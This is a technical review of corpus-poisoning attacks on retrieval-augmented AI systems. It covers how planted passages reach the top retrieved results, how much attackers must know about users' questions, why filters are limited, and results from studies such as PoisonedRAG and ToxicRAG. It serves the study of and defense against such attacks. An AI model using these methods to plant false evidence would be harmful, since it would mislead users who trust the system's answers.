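# Corpus poisoning aimed at a user's likely questions: what attackers need to know and which retrieval defenses work

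## How retrieval works and what it means to poison a corpus

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection that a search system draws on, so that the system returns them for questions the attacker has in mind. The attacker does not alter the search software or any AI model. A web page, a forum comment or an edit to an encyclopedia article may be enough. Web search engines have dealt with this kind of manipulation since the 1990s. AI assistants have made it a more serious problem, because many of them now search before they answer, and a planted passage can shape the answer without the user opening the page it came from. The danger depends on how much the attacker must know in advance, especially about what people will ask, and on whether checks inside the search system can keep planted text out.

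### From a question to a ranked list

A search system's retrieval corpus is the collection of passages it can return. When a question comes in, a component called the retriever scores the passages, sorts them by score, and keeps the best k, often five or ten. The two main families of retriever compute the score differently.

A lexical retriever looks for shared words. The standard method, BM25, adds up a contribution from every word *w* of the question *q* that occurs in the passage *p*:

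$$\text{score}(q,p)=\sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,p)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,p)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|p|}{L}\right)}$$

Here *f(w,p)* is how often the word occurs in the passage, |*p*| is the passage's length and *L* is the average passage length in the corpus. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is higher for rarer words. The constant k₁ controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word shrinks, and b controls how much long passages are penalized. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) uses the usual values, k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75. With these values, ten occurrences of a word in a passage of average length add slightly less than twice as much to the score as one occurrence. A passage therefore scores well by containing many of the question's rarer words, and gains little by repeating one of them.

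A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, long lists of numbers called embeddings. It scores each passage by the dot product of its vector and the question's, or by their cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length one). The system computes the passage vectors in advance, so at question time it only has to embed the question and find the nearest passage vectors. Training moves questions close to the passages that answer them, so a question about heart attacks can find a passage on myocardial infarction even if the two share no words. *A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) stresses this advantage. Because of the geometry of embeddings, training can also let one passage lie close to many differently worded questions.

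Word matching with BM25 can still outperform dense retrieval. Akarsu and colleagues ran 23,088 questions against 7,318 financial documents, and BM25 put the right document in the top five for 64.4% of them, compared with 58.7% for a commercial dense retriever. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared retrieval methods as corpora grow and found that BM25 did best at scale. Many systems use a hybrid retriever, which merges the ranked lists from both methods. In the financial test, this raised the figure to 69.5%, and adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate, raised it to 81.6%. Merging also makes it more important for a planted passage to rank in both lists. Under the formula Akarsu and colleagues used, a passage that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other scores lower than one that ranks fiftieth in both.

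Some systems also reword the question before or during the search. In one set-up in the same financial test, a language model rated the first results as too poor for 63% of the questions, which triggered a rewrite. An attacker who knows exactly what a user typed may therefore not know what query the retriever received.

### From the ranked list to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system adds the k highest-ranked passages to a prompt with the user's question and the operator's instructions, and a language model writes an answer from that prompt. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia et al., 2025) divides the process into eight steps. For poisoning, the important boundary is between the fifth step, where the retriever selects the top k passages, and the sixth, where the system adds them to the prompt, because a passage ranked below the top k has no influence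 on the answer.

A planted passage must therefore meet the two conditions set out in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). Under the retrieval condition, the passage must reach the top k for the target question. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer when the passage is in its context. The two can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but would not supply the attacker's answer.

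### What counts as corpus poisoning

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used "corpus poisoning" for attacks that change only the corpus, not the retriever or its training data. A corpus C becomes C ∪ A, where A is a much smaller set of poisoned passages, and the attack reaches a question when at least one passage from A is in the top k results. Terminology varies. Zou and colleagues use "knowledge corruption", and Arzanipour and colleagues define nearly the same thing as data poisoning.

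That last name is easy to confuse with training-data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into the material a model learns from. This alters the model itself, and Zou and colleagues point out that it is hard to do to a model that a large technology company trains and releases. Corpus poisoning acts later, when the system looks something up. It can begin to work as soon as the system indexes the poisoned passage, and in a plain RAG system it should stop once the operator deletes that passage.

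Prompt injection is more closely related to corpus poisoning. The attacker hides instructions in ordinary-looking content and hopes the language model will obey them, whereas a poisoned passage in the narrower sense only has to look like evidence. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the injected document as a common vehicle for misleading evidence, an instruction, or text that is retrieved only when the user's question contains a secret trigger phrase. Attacks with triggers need a way to get the phrase into the user's question, so they don't suit an attacker who can only guess what people will ask.

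Hidden instructions in a web page are harmless to a RAG system that never retrieves the page, so measurements of retrieval are relevant to prompt injection too. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared planted passages with and without injection text from a public benchmark. A small dense retriever returned the passages without injection text for 100% of the questions and the passages with it for at least 98.8%, so retrieval depended almost entirely on the match with the question.

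Corpus poisoning descends from search engine spam. Early web spammers, mostly seeking money, filled pages with popular search terms, built networks of sites that linked to one another, and showed search engines a different page from the one visitors saw. Search companies responded with spam filters and ranking signals that are harder to fake, and by 2000 this contest had become a research field called adversarial information retrieval. Zhong and colleagues suggested that corpus poisoning could become a new tool for search spammers. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, treat their own attack as search-engine optimization and use keyword stuffing as a baseline. Classic spam had to get a person to click on one of a list of links, whereas a passage in a RAG system goes straight to a model that summarises it, and reported campaigns have begun to target AI answers for that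 reason.

### What an attacker may know or control

Published attacks differ widely in the advantages they give the attacker, which concern the retriever, the existing corpus, a place to publish, and the user's questions. An attack's success rate means little unless the reader knows which of these advantages the attacker had.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the retriever's internals and can compute exactly how a change of wording moves a passage's score. This is plausible because many products use openly published retrievers. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that one small model had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025. Papers define "black-box" differently. For Zou and colleagues, the attacker can neither inspect the retriever nor send it questions, while Tran and colleagues let a black-box attacker send questions and study the ranked results. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker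 doesn't even know which retriever is used, but the paper describes this setting as not "knowledge-free" because the attacker still knows the target questions.

To be retrieved, a planted passage must outscore the honest passage that would otherwise rank k-th. This is easier on subjects about which little has been written. Most attackers in the literature cannot read the corpus, so they don't know what score they have to beat. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve earlier methods, only two of which relied on knowledge of the corpus.

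Every corpus-poisoning attack needs a place to publish. Zou and colleagues list malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news, websites the attacker runs, and insiders who can write to a company's private files. They cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Most laboratory experiments skip this step and insert the passages directly into the index. *ToxicRAG* explicitly treats whether a real system would grant such access as out of scope. Laboratory success rates therefore apply only once the passage is in the index. On the open web, a crawler must first find the page and the search engine must keep it.

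Knowledge of the questions varies most, and it separates the experiments better than anything else. It falls into four levels.

| Level | What the attacker has | Questions that test the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The wording of each target question | The same questions |
| Sample on a topic | Some real questions about one subject, such as a public figure | Other questions on that subject |
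| Broad sample | Real questions on all kinds of subjects | Other questions, from the same source or a different one |
| Only a guess | No real questions, only ideas about what people might ask | Real questions that the attacker never saw |

The first three levels follow Ben-Tov and Sharif, who call them "Knows All", "Knows What" and "Knows (Almost) Nothing". They argue that the topic level is closest to what a real manipulator wants, since someone who spreads a rumour about a politician wants to reach everyone who asks about that politician, however they phrase the question. The query distribution (the questions people are likely to ask and how likely each one is) is then narrow but still open-ended. In the clearest case of guessing, from Chen and colleagues, a language model generates the questions an attacker expects, and the test uses real ones. Even so, their attacker chooses the document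 and the fact to falsify, and the test questions concern that same document, so the attacker guesses only the wording.

These levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty, because attackers with a broad sample usually also have a broad aim, and reaching people who ask about anything may be harder than guessing how they will phrase a question about one fact. An attacker's knowledge can also fall between levels. Sung and colleagues gave their attacker only some of the words in each question. On 162 longer queries from a collection of scientific claims, an attacker who knew two random words got a planted passage into the top ten for 39.5% of the queries, and one who knew four did so for 89.5%.

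The value of knowing the questions also depends on the type of retriever. BM25 matches words, so it resists an attacker who does not know how a question is worded. It returned none of the passages that Zhong and colleagues built from a broad sample of questions. Sung and colleagues' attacker had each full question, and on the scientific claims BM25 returned a planted passage every time.

Researchers have been moving away from attacks that depend on knowing the user's exact question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 64 works mainly about attacks and classed 31 of them as aiming at unknown future questions, or at records the attacker explores during the attack.

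### How to measure success

Suppose an attacker adds ten passages to a corpus of a million. The poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the corpus, is 0.001%. Researchers then test the system on 200 held-out questions, which were not used to build the attack. For 130 of them, at least one of the ten passages reaches the top 10, so the retrieval success rate is 65%. For 70 of those 130, the final answer changes to what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is 35% if calculated over all 200 questions and 54% if calculated over only the 130.

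Retrieval success has several names. Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k, and Sung and colleagues call it target exposure. Zhong and colleagues call it the attack success rate, although their main experiments don't use a language model.

Attack success rates can mislead because papers use different denominators. Zou and colleagues count every target question, while Chen and colleagues appear to count only the cases where the poison was retrieved. For one biomedical test, Chen and colleagues report a retrieval success rate of 75.7% and an attack success rate of 78.34%, which is impossible if both cover all questions. The test had 1,000 trials, and 593 successes among the 757 retrieved cases gives 78.34%, so the rate over all trials was about 59%. When they raised k from 5 to 20, this overall rate hardly changed, at about 60%, because retrieval success rose to 95.1% while their attack success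 rate fell to 62.78%. Read alone, that fall would suggest that the extra honest passages had diluted the poison.

A person or a program also has to decide whether an answer says what the attacker wanted. In Chen and colleagues' test on news events, the measured attack success rate was 74.8% with a language model as judge and 23.2% with an older automatic classifier. The language model's judgments matched human labels far better.

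A poisoning rate is hard to interpret without the size of the corpus. Five passages per question made up about 0.1% of the small collections that Sung and colleagues used, but would be about 0.0002% of the 2.7 million texts in one of Zou and colleagues' tests. The attacker's effort is the same in both cases, so the number of passages per target is usually more informative.

A retrieval-side defense acts on the corpus, the retriever or the retrieved passages before the language model writes anything. A lower attack success rate does not prove that such a defense works, because a system can also lower the rate by refusing to answer. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from an assistant for building rules. With one set of defenses, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, and the assistant answered every question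 and got 85.7% of the poisoned items right. With another, no attack succeeded, but the assistant answered only 20% of the questions and got 16.7% right. A defense can also introduce errors, so *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) compares answers to the same questions from clean and poisoned corpora, with the defense on and off.

A defense's results also depend on whether the attacker knew about it. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense, and a filter that stops only attackers who lack that knowledge gives limited protection. Filters also have a false-positive rate, which is the share of honest passages they remove. In the corpus of a million passages, a filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would remove about 10,000 honest passages to catch at most ten poisoned ones.

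## Theory: why one passage can rank for many questions

An attacker who cannot predict a user's exact question needs a passage that ranks well for many likely questions. With a dense retriever, whether such a passage can exist depends largely on how closely the embeddings of those questions cluster and how well legitimate passages already match the questions.

### Matching the average question

Ben-Tov and Sharif start from what the attacker would like to maximize: the probability that a question from the query distribution returns a poisoned passage. With one poisoned passage *p* and a sample *Q* of *n* questions, the attacker can estimate this as

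$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\left[\,s(q,p)>\varepsilon_q\,\right]$$

Here *s(q,p)* is the similarity score and *ε_q* is the score of the honest passage that ranks k-th for question *q*. Each question counts as 1 if the poisoned passage beats that score and 0 otherwise.

This count is awkward to work with, because the scores to beat are usually unknown and a near miss counts the same as a hopeless one. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore replace it with the average similarity between the passage and the questions. Since the similarity is a dot product of embeddings *E*, the average can move inside:

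$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(p)=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\right)\cdot E(p)$$

Whether the attacker has a sample of ten targeted questions or ten thousand, the estimated goal is now to match a single vector, their average embedding. The remaining difficulty is finding text whose embedding is close to that average.

The same algebra gives an upper limit on how well one passage can match the questions. Under cosine similarity every embedding has length one, but the average of the question embeddings is shorter unless they all coincide. The length of this average vector is the highest average similarity that any single passage can reach, and its square is the average similarity between pairs of questions in the sample. The attacker's limit is therefore high when the questions resemble one another.

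Average similarity is only a proxy for the number of questions a passage ranks for. Ben-Tov and Sharif tracked both while optimizing single passages on several subjects, and found that they rose together. They also write that fully maximizing the average guarantees that the passage ranks in the top k. This claim is too strong under cosine similarity, as a small example shows.

### A two-dimensional example

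Suppose embeddings have two dimensions. Each embedding is then a direction on a flat page, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. In a narrow group of questions, half lie 10 degrees to the left of a center and half lie 10 degrees to the right. In a wide group, the angle is 60 degrees on each side. The best legitimate passage has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with every question, and the system returns only the passage with the highest similarity.

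A poisoned passage at the center has a similarity of 0.985 with the questions in the narrow group, so it outscores the honest passages for all of them. Its similarity with the questions in the wide group is 0.5, which is too low to outscore the honest passages for any of them. The poisoned passage outscores the honest ones only for questions within about 37 degrees of it, the angle at which similarity falls to 0.8.

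Narrow, predictable interests are therefore more exposed than varied ones. Questions about one public figure or one product tend to lie close together, so a passage aimed at their middle can reach most of them. A passage aimed at the middle of politics, cooking and tax law may not be close to any question people ask. Good coverage by legitimate passages also reduces exposure. If the best legitimate passages scored 0.99 instead of 0.8, they would outrank the poisoned passage even for the narrow group of questions.

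Average similarity can also be misleading for the wide group. If the attacker moves the passage from the center to the questions on the right, its similarity becomes 1 with half the group and −0.5 with the other half. The average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, but the passage now reaches half of the questions instead of none.

### Several passages and the covering problem

Two poisoned passages, one on each side, would reach the whole wide group. One poisoned passage above a question's threshold is enough, so an attacker with several passages wants to spread them so that as many questions as possible are within reach of at least one. This is like choosing sites for a few fire stations so that most houses are within ten minutes of one. Ben-Tov and Sharif relate it to the classic set cover problem and conclude that it is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves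 every case exactly.

That does little to help defenders, because an attacker can settle for a good arrangement instead of the best one. Ben-Tov and Sharif divide the sample questions into clusters, one per passage, and treat each cluster as a separate single-passage problem. In simulations, k-means, a standard clustering method, did best overall, even compared with covering procedures that had access to the corpus. One of those procedures did slightly better than k-means for some retrievers when the attacker had few passages, by about half a percentage point in one case.

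The number of passages is a more serious limit. On the flat page, five passages that each reach 37 degrees either way would cover every direction. Most of the retrievers in the study use 768 dimensions, where two random directions are typically nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Five passages would cover almost none of such a space if questions were spread evenly through it, but real embeddings are much less evenly spread.

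### Hubness

In high-dimensional spaces, a few points, called hubs, are often among the nearest neighbors of a disproportionate number of others. This tendency is called hubness, and an attacker can try to exploit it by creating a hub. According to *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026), Zhang and colleagues used 100 text queries to craft a hub for an image search system, and it became the top result for more than 21,000 test queries, or 84% of them. Images are easier to manipulate this way than text, because an attacker can change pixels by tiny amounts but must choose whole words.

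Natural hubs are far weaker than crafted ones. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) counted how many of about 5,600 reference questions returned each of 100,000 financial and biomedical documents in the top ten. Half of the strongest natural hubs appeared for no more than about 0.1% of the questions. Vectors that Pathak and Sharma crafted to dominate one topic appeared for 93% of that topic's questions and 21% of all reference questions. Definitions and overviews were no more hub-like than random documents, so broad subject matter does not make a document a hub.

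In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why a central position is so favorable. If the stored vectors follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the squared distance between two random vectors is, on average, about twice the squared distance from one of them to the center. In many dimensions, actual distances stay close to these averages, so the center is usually nearer to a stored vector than any other stored vector is. Real collections have almost no vectors near the center, which leaves that position open to an attacker.

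Their theorem applies only when the variation is spread over enough dimensions, with no single direction dominating. The required number of dimensions grows with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors, because a larger collection contains more close neighbors by chance. Consistent with the theorem, measurements on real embeddings showed that the overall center lost its advantage as the collection grew to 100,000 vectors. But the centers of clusters of about 100 vectors remained the nearest neighbor for at least 74% of vectors at every collection size. Occupying all those cluster centers would take about 1,000 vectors, or 1% of the collection, which is far higher than the poisoning rate assumed for most text attacks. Li and colleagues also insert vectors directly into the database, so they don't need to find text that matches them.

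### Crowded embeddings

Many retrievers place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors. This is called anisotropy. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, measured the average cosine similarity between pairs of questions in five retrievers. It ranged from 0.06 in MiniLM, a small and popular model, to 0.74 in E5-large. By the algebra above, the square root of this average is the highest average similarity that one vector could have with all the questions, which is about 0.25 in MiniLM and 0.86 in E5-large.

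Crowding raises the scores of honest passages too, so a passage with high similarity to a question may still not rank. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested unrelated toxic statements against 50 questions. The statements' average similarity to the questions was 0.02 in MiniLM and 0.69 in a smaller version of E5, but neither retriever placed any of them in the top ten. An attacker gains from crowding only if it raises the questions' similarity to their center more than it raises their similarity to the competing honest passages.

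Ben-Tov and Sharif suspect that this often happens, since more widely spread questions should take more passages to cover. When they aimed a single passage at questions on one subject, it reached the top ten for 43% of held-out questions in E5 and 12% in MiniLM. Crowding also links a passage's success on one topic to its success elsewhere. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma tried to craft vectors that appeared often for one topic and rarely for others, but the two rates fell together, and by the time a vector appeared for almost no other questions, it appeared for only 7% of questions on its own topic. The exception was a collection on COVID-19, a tight, isolated subject, where a vector could dominate the topic without appearing widely.

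Ben-Tov and Sharif use "anisotropy" to mean that embeddings share a common direction, while Li and colleagues use it to mean that embeddings vary more around their center in some directions than in others. A retriever can have a lot of one and little of the other. This difference in terms explains most of the apparent conflict between Ben-Tov and Sharif's account and the theorem by Li and colleagues, which fails when anisotropy is severe.

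### Why long vectors can win

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, but a plain dot product does not:

$$E(q)\cdot E(p)=\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(p)\rVert\cos\theta$$

In the two-dimensional example, a passage at the center had a similarity of only 0.5 with the wide group. Under dot-product scoring, if its vector were twice as long as the others, it would score 1.0 with that group and outscore the honest passages for every question in both groups. A long enough vector could in theory outscore every other passage for any question less than 90 degrees away from it.

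The vector must come from actual text, which limits how long it can get, and the limit varies by retriever. In an example from Ben-Tov and Sharif, the dot-product model Contriever-MS scored passages against a question about a film cowboy's horse. The best unpoisoned passage scored 1.97, the question compared with itself scored 2.36, and the poisoned passage scored 4.29. With a cosine retriever, no passage could score higher than the question compared with itself. Across the dot-product models they tested, longer crafted vectors were associated with higher attack success. An unusually long vector can also reveal a poisoned passage, and some filters check for it.

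### What goes with vulnerability

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested nine retrievers and identified three factors that correlate with successful attacks: dot-product scoring, anisotropy, and a narrow range of targeted questions. With one passage aimed at one subject, the average success rate was 63% for the four dot-product models and 26% for the five cosine models. But most of that gap comes from two closely related dot-product models, Contriever and Contriever-MS, at more than 99% each. Attacks succeeded less often against the other two dot-product models (29% and 25%) than against the two most vulnerable cosine models (51% and 43%).

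The retrievers also differ in architecture and training data. Contriever is the only one of the nine that was not trained on the question collection used in the tests. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers may be weaker on unfamiliar kinds of questions, but Contriever-MS was trained on that collection and was almost as vulnerable to the single-subject attack. They leave the causes to future work. One way to test them would be to train retrievers that differ only in their scoring rule or degree of crowding.

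One suggested defense is to train retrievers to spread their embeddings more evenly, which might deter attacks. Pathak and Sharma give a reason for doubt in *Coverage Is Not Containment*. They studied an attacker who surrounds one known question with ten vectors, each of which looks ordinary by itself. Even with filters in place, these vectors took between 7.6 and 9.3 of the top ten places, depending on the retriever. They took 8.3 in MiniLM, which had the least crowded embeddings of the five retrievers. A more even spread may make it harder for one passage to rank for many questions, but it does not stop an attacker from placing several passages around one question.

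### A simulated ideal attack

Finding text with a chosen embedding takes a lot of computation and never succeeds perfectly. To study the geometry without this difficulty, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an attacker who could place vectors exactly where they should go according to the theory. They divided the sample questions into clusters, put a vector at the center of each, and measured for how many held-out questions the retriever returned one of these vectors. For dot-product models, they gave each vector a length that only 1% of honest passages exceed.

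With ten passages aimed at one subject, the real text attack achieved most of the simulation's success on every retriever, so better wording would have added relatively little under the same plan. Because the simulation takes little computation, it was also used to estimate what 1,000 passages could do against a broad range of questions. Testing that with real text would have taken too much computation.

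The simulation does not give a strict upper limit. It is ideal only for maximizing average similarity, and in the wide-group example a different position could reach more questions. There may also be a better way to divide the questions, and real text can produce longer vectors than the simulation allows, as happened with Contriever-MS. In practice, an attacker may also do worse than the simulation, because there may be no text whose embedding lies at the chosen point. When Pathak and Sharma turned their crafted hub vectors into word sequences, the average cosine similarity to the intended vector was 0.86, and the text was not fluent. Simulated results for large numbers of passages are therefore estimates of exposure that no one has shown an attacker could reach.

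### What a filter can detect before anyone asks

Wide reach makes an attacker's passage easier to detect. A passage that would appear for a fifth of all reference questions stands out, and an operator can check for this as soon as it arrives. Passages gathered around one target question are less conspicuous because each would appear for few others. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma derive a limit on how well any filter based on this kind of check can work against them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) call this limit the coverage bound in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*.

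The bound applies to a filter that judges a batch of new documents using only their embeddings and a fixed set of reference questions. The filter has no information about what users are asking or who supplied the documents. Let *A* be the probability distribution of attack batches and *B* that of honest batches of the same size. Then, for every such filter,

$$\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\text{TV}(A,B)$$

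Recall is the share of attack batches that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest batches that it flags. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *A* and *B* assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The bound holds because "the filter flags this batch" is one such event, so its probability can differ between *A* and *B* by at most TV. If the distance were 0.05, a filter that flagged 1% of honest batches could catch at most 6% of attacks.

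The inequality is a standard fact about probability, but it matters in practice only if the distance is small. Pathak and Sharma argue that it is, because an honest upload on a niche subject, like an attack, is a group of similar documents in a region that few reference questions cover. To test this, they trained a classifier on thousands of batches. It perfectly separated attacks from ordinary uploads, including those on niche topics. They then built honest batches from real documents and placed them in the same kind of location as the attacks. The classifier did no better than chance at telling these batches from attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate on a mixture that included such batches, it caught 4.2% of attacks.

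These results make the limit plausible but don't prove that it applies in practice. One classifier's failure doesn't rule out a better one. More importantly, the researchers put the honest batches in the difficult location themselves, and it is unknown how often real uploads land there. If they rarely do, a filter could reject everything there and lose few of them.

The bound also does not rule out filters that use other information, such as a document's source or the user's question. Kumar and Sahaym identify observing the question as the way around the bound. Pathak and Sharma themselves use demand, the pattern of questions that retrieve a new group of documents. Documents on a real niche topic should be retrieved for a variety of questions, while a planted group should be retrieved almost only for its target question. Measuring demand requires a record of many users' questions, and the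 signal is weaker when the target question is popular.

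## Experiments in which the attacker knows the exact question

The most widely studied attacks assume that the attacker knows the exact question and has already chosen a false answer to it. This is the easiest case for the attacker because a planted passage only has to be similar to one known question. The attacker can copy that question into the passage, and few texts would be a closer match.

### PoisonedRAG

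Zou and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments with PoisonedRAG, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. In their running example, the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook" when asked who heads OpenAI. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They had GPT-4 supply a wrong answer to each question and checked that it was wrong. They then added five short passages supporting each wrong answer to the corpus. The system retrieved five passages for each question.

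The attacker could not read the corpus or send questions to the language model. The black-box version relied on including the question's words in the passage, and the white-box version tuned the wording against the retriever. In the results below, Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers.

| Question collection | Honest passages in the corpus | Correct answers before the attack | Black-box attack success | White-box attack success |
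|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 99% | 94% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 91% | 90% |

The black-box attack's success rate ranged from 88% to 99% across the eight language models in the study. It was still at least 94% for the same questions on a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Retrieved text can override an answer the system would otherwise get right. On Natural Questions, the system answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly without the attack, and the attack succeeded on 97, so it must have replaced at least 67 correct answers with the attacker's.

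White-box access to the retriever made little difference, because an attacker who has the exact question can already get a passage to the top without it. Zou and colleagues suggest that the tuning sometimes slightly damaged the meaning of the false text, which would explain why the white-box attack did worse in some cases.

They also tested separately whether a planted passage is retrieved and whether it produces the false answer. A passage containing only the question always reached the top five but produced the false answer at most 6% of the time. The false text without the question succeeded on 69% of Natural Questions and 57% of MS MARCO questions, because the retriever returned fewer of the passages. On HotpotQA it succeeded every time, so the false text there was close enough to the question to be retrieved without repeating it.

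### How much depends on five passages

In this experiment, the attacker planted five passages per question and the system retrieved five, so poisoned passages could fill the whole context. In the black-box test, 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned on Natural Questions and practically all were on HotpotQA. The language model therefore rarely received any honest passages, and the headline rates are weak evidence of how it weighs conflicting sources. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages for each HotpotQA question, so that about a tenth of the context was poisoned, black-box success fell from 99% to 41%, which is still high for such a small share.

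Later experiments also found that a single planted passage can succeed. *Prevented is Not Protected* repeated the attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, using a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. With one planted passage, 35 answers on HotpotQA and 42 on Natural Questions endorsed it. With five, 77 and 59 did. In most successful cases, one of the planted passages alone was enough to reproduce the false answer, so extra passages seem to help mainly by giving the attacker more chances and crowding out legitimate text.

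Even with five passages, these rates are well below the original ones. The gap on Natural Questions is 38 percentage points, or 13 if every answer that the judge marked as uncertain counts as a success. Scoring may explain part of the gap. Zou and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it contained the false answer anywhere, even if only to reject it. But when they read the black-box answers themselves, their rates fell by no more than five points, so scoring probably isn't the whole explanation.

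Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *RefineRAG*, also found lower success rates for the original attack. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's black-box version succeeded 54% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 61% against Vicuna 7B, compared with the 97% and 88% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The retrieval results were almost identical in the two studies, so the difference comes from how the models used the passages or how the researchers scored the answers. Wang and colleagues required a strict match with the false answer. The finding that an attacker with the exact question can get text retrieved has held up better than the original attack success rates.

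### One passage per question

Several later attacks still assume that the attacker knows the question, but use fewer than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one passage per question, on the grounds that this is more feasible and less conspicuous. *ToxicRAG* uses the same limit. Its passages present the false answer as a recent update to an accepted fact, which gives the language model a reason to discount unpoisoned passages that contradict it.

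The tests covered 100 questions from each of the three collections that Zou and colleagues used, with four language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. ToxicRAG's success rate was 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA, and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO. PoisonedRAG, cut to one passage per question, succeeded between 22% and 46% of the time, even though its passages ranked higher. On Natural Questions, a planted passage came first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and for 47% under ToxicRAG. Once a passage is in the context, its persuasiveness can matter more than its rank.

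Poisoned passages were very easy to retrieve in this experiment, however, because the index held few other relevant passages. In the main tests, the only honest passages were those the benchmarks list as relevant to the sampled questions. For Natural Questions, the index held 115 to 127 honest passages and 100 poisoned ones, so close to half of it was poisoned, compared with a tiny fraction of a percent in PoisonedRAG's tests. On average, more than two of the five passages retrieved for a question were poisoned, although only one of the 100 had been written for that question.

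MS MARCO, with 9,139 honest passages, was a harder test, and the retriever returned a planted passage for only 66% of questions. The attack succeeded on 61% to 63% of questions, so the answer must have followed the planted text nearly every time it was retrieved. In a separate test that enlarged the HotpotQA index to as many as 100,000 honest passages, ToxicRAG's success varied less with index size than that of one earlier single-passage attack.

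ToxicRAG's lead over its strongest competitor, which ranges from 0 to 11 points, is also uncertain because each figure comes from a single run and the attacks may have been tested on different questions. Two runs of ToxicRAG with nominally the same settings, both using Llama 3 8B, gave 88% and 71% on Natural Questions, a larger difference than any of the leads.

### Unknown systems and divided documents

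*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that a planted passage stays whole. Real systems usually cut a document into short chunks before indexing it, and a cut can fall in the middle of the passage. Most experiments avoid this problem by inserting short passages that are not cut. In *Confundo*, the attacker cannot query the target system and does not know which retriever or language model it uses or where the cuts will fall.

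The researchers trained a small language model to write the planted text. In principle, the training rewards text that still works when only part of it survives being split into chunks, when the question is reworded, and when the retriever is unfamiliar. The target system divided documents into chunks of 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) and retrieved three. With one planted text of about 31 words per question, the attack succeeded on 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books, compared with 54% for the best of four earlier attacks. Without the part of the training that prepares the text for such processing, the success rate fell to about 60%.

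Retrievers that were not used in the training, including BM25 and a hybrid engine, also returned the planted text almost every time. The approach worked on controversial questions as well as factual ones, raising one model's share of negatively worded answers on the controversial questions from 6% to 60%.

Hu and colleagues' generator did well at writing passages for questions it had not been trained on, but the attacker still had to give it each target question first. It reached 74% on new questions about news articles, and 78% when all its training had been on Harry Potter. Hu and colleagues conclude that the generator can work "without prior knowledge of target questions or datasets", which is true of its training but not of the attack.

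RefineRAG makes a similar assumption about the target system. The attacker improves the wording using a publicly available retriever as a stand-in for the unknown one. With five passages per question, the attack reached 90% on Natural Questions and 83% on MS MARCO against Llama 2 7B. But the stand-in and the target were both Contriever in these main tests, so the figures are closer to a white-box result than the threat model suggests.

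Researchers have kept the assumption that the attacker knows the question while dropping most of the others. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the attacker can add only one document and learns about the target system by asking it a few questions, as any user could. The attack still targets one exact question, chosen in advance.

### Reworded questions

In four published tests, the user rewords the question the attacker knows, and the researchers leave the planted text unchanged.

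| Attack | Questions | Success with the original wording | Success with reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box (Zou and colleagues) | Natural Questions | 97% | 87% |
| | HotpotQA | 99% | 93% |
| | MS MARCO | 91% | 79% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 97% | 93% |
| | HotpotQA | 94% | 86% |
| | MS MARCO | 90% | 81% |
| Confundo (Hu and colleagues) | Harry Potter | 88% | 81% |
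| CodePoisonRAG | Programming tasks | 93% | 92% |

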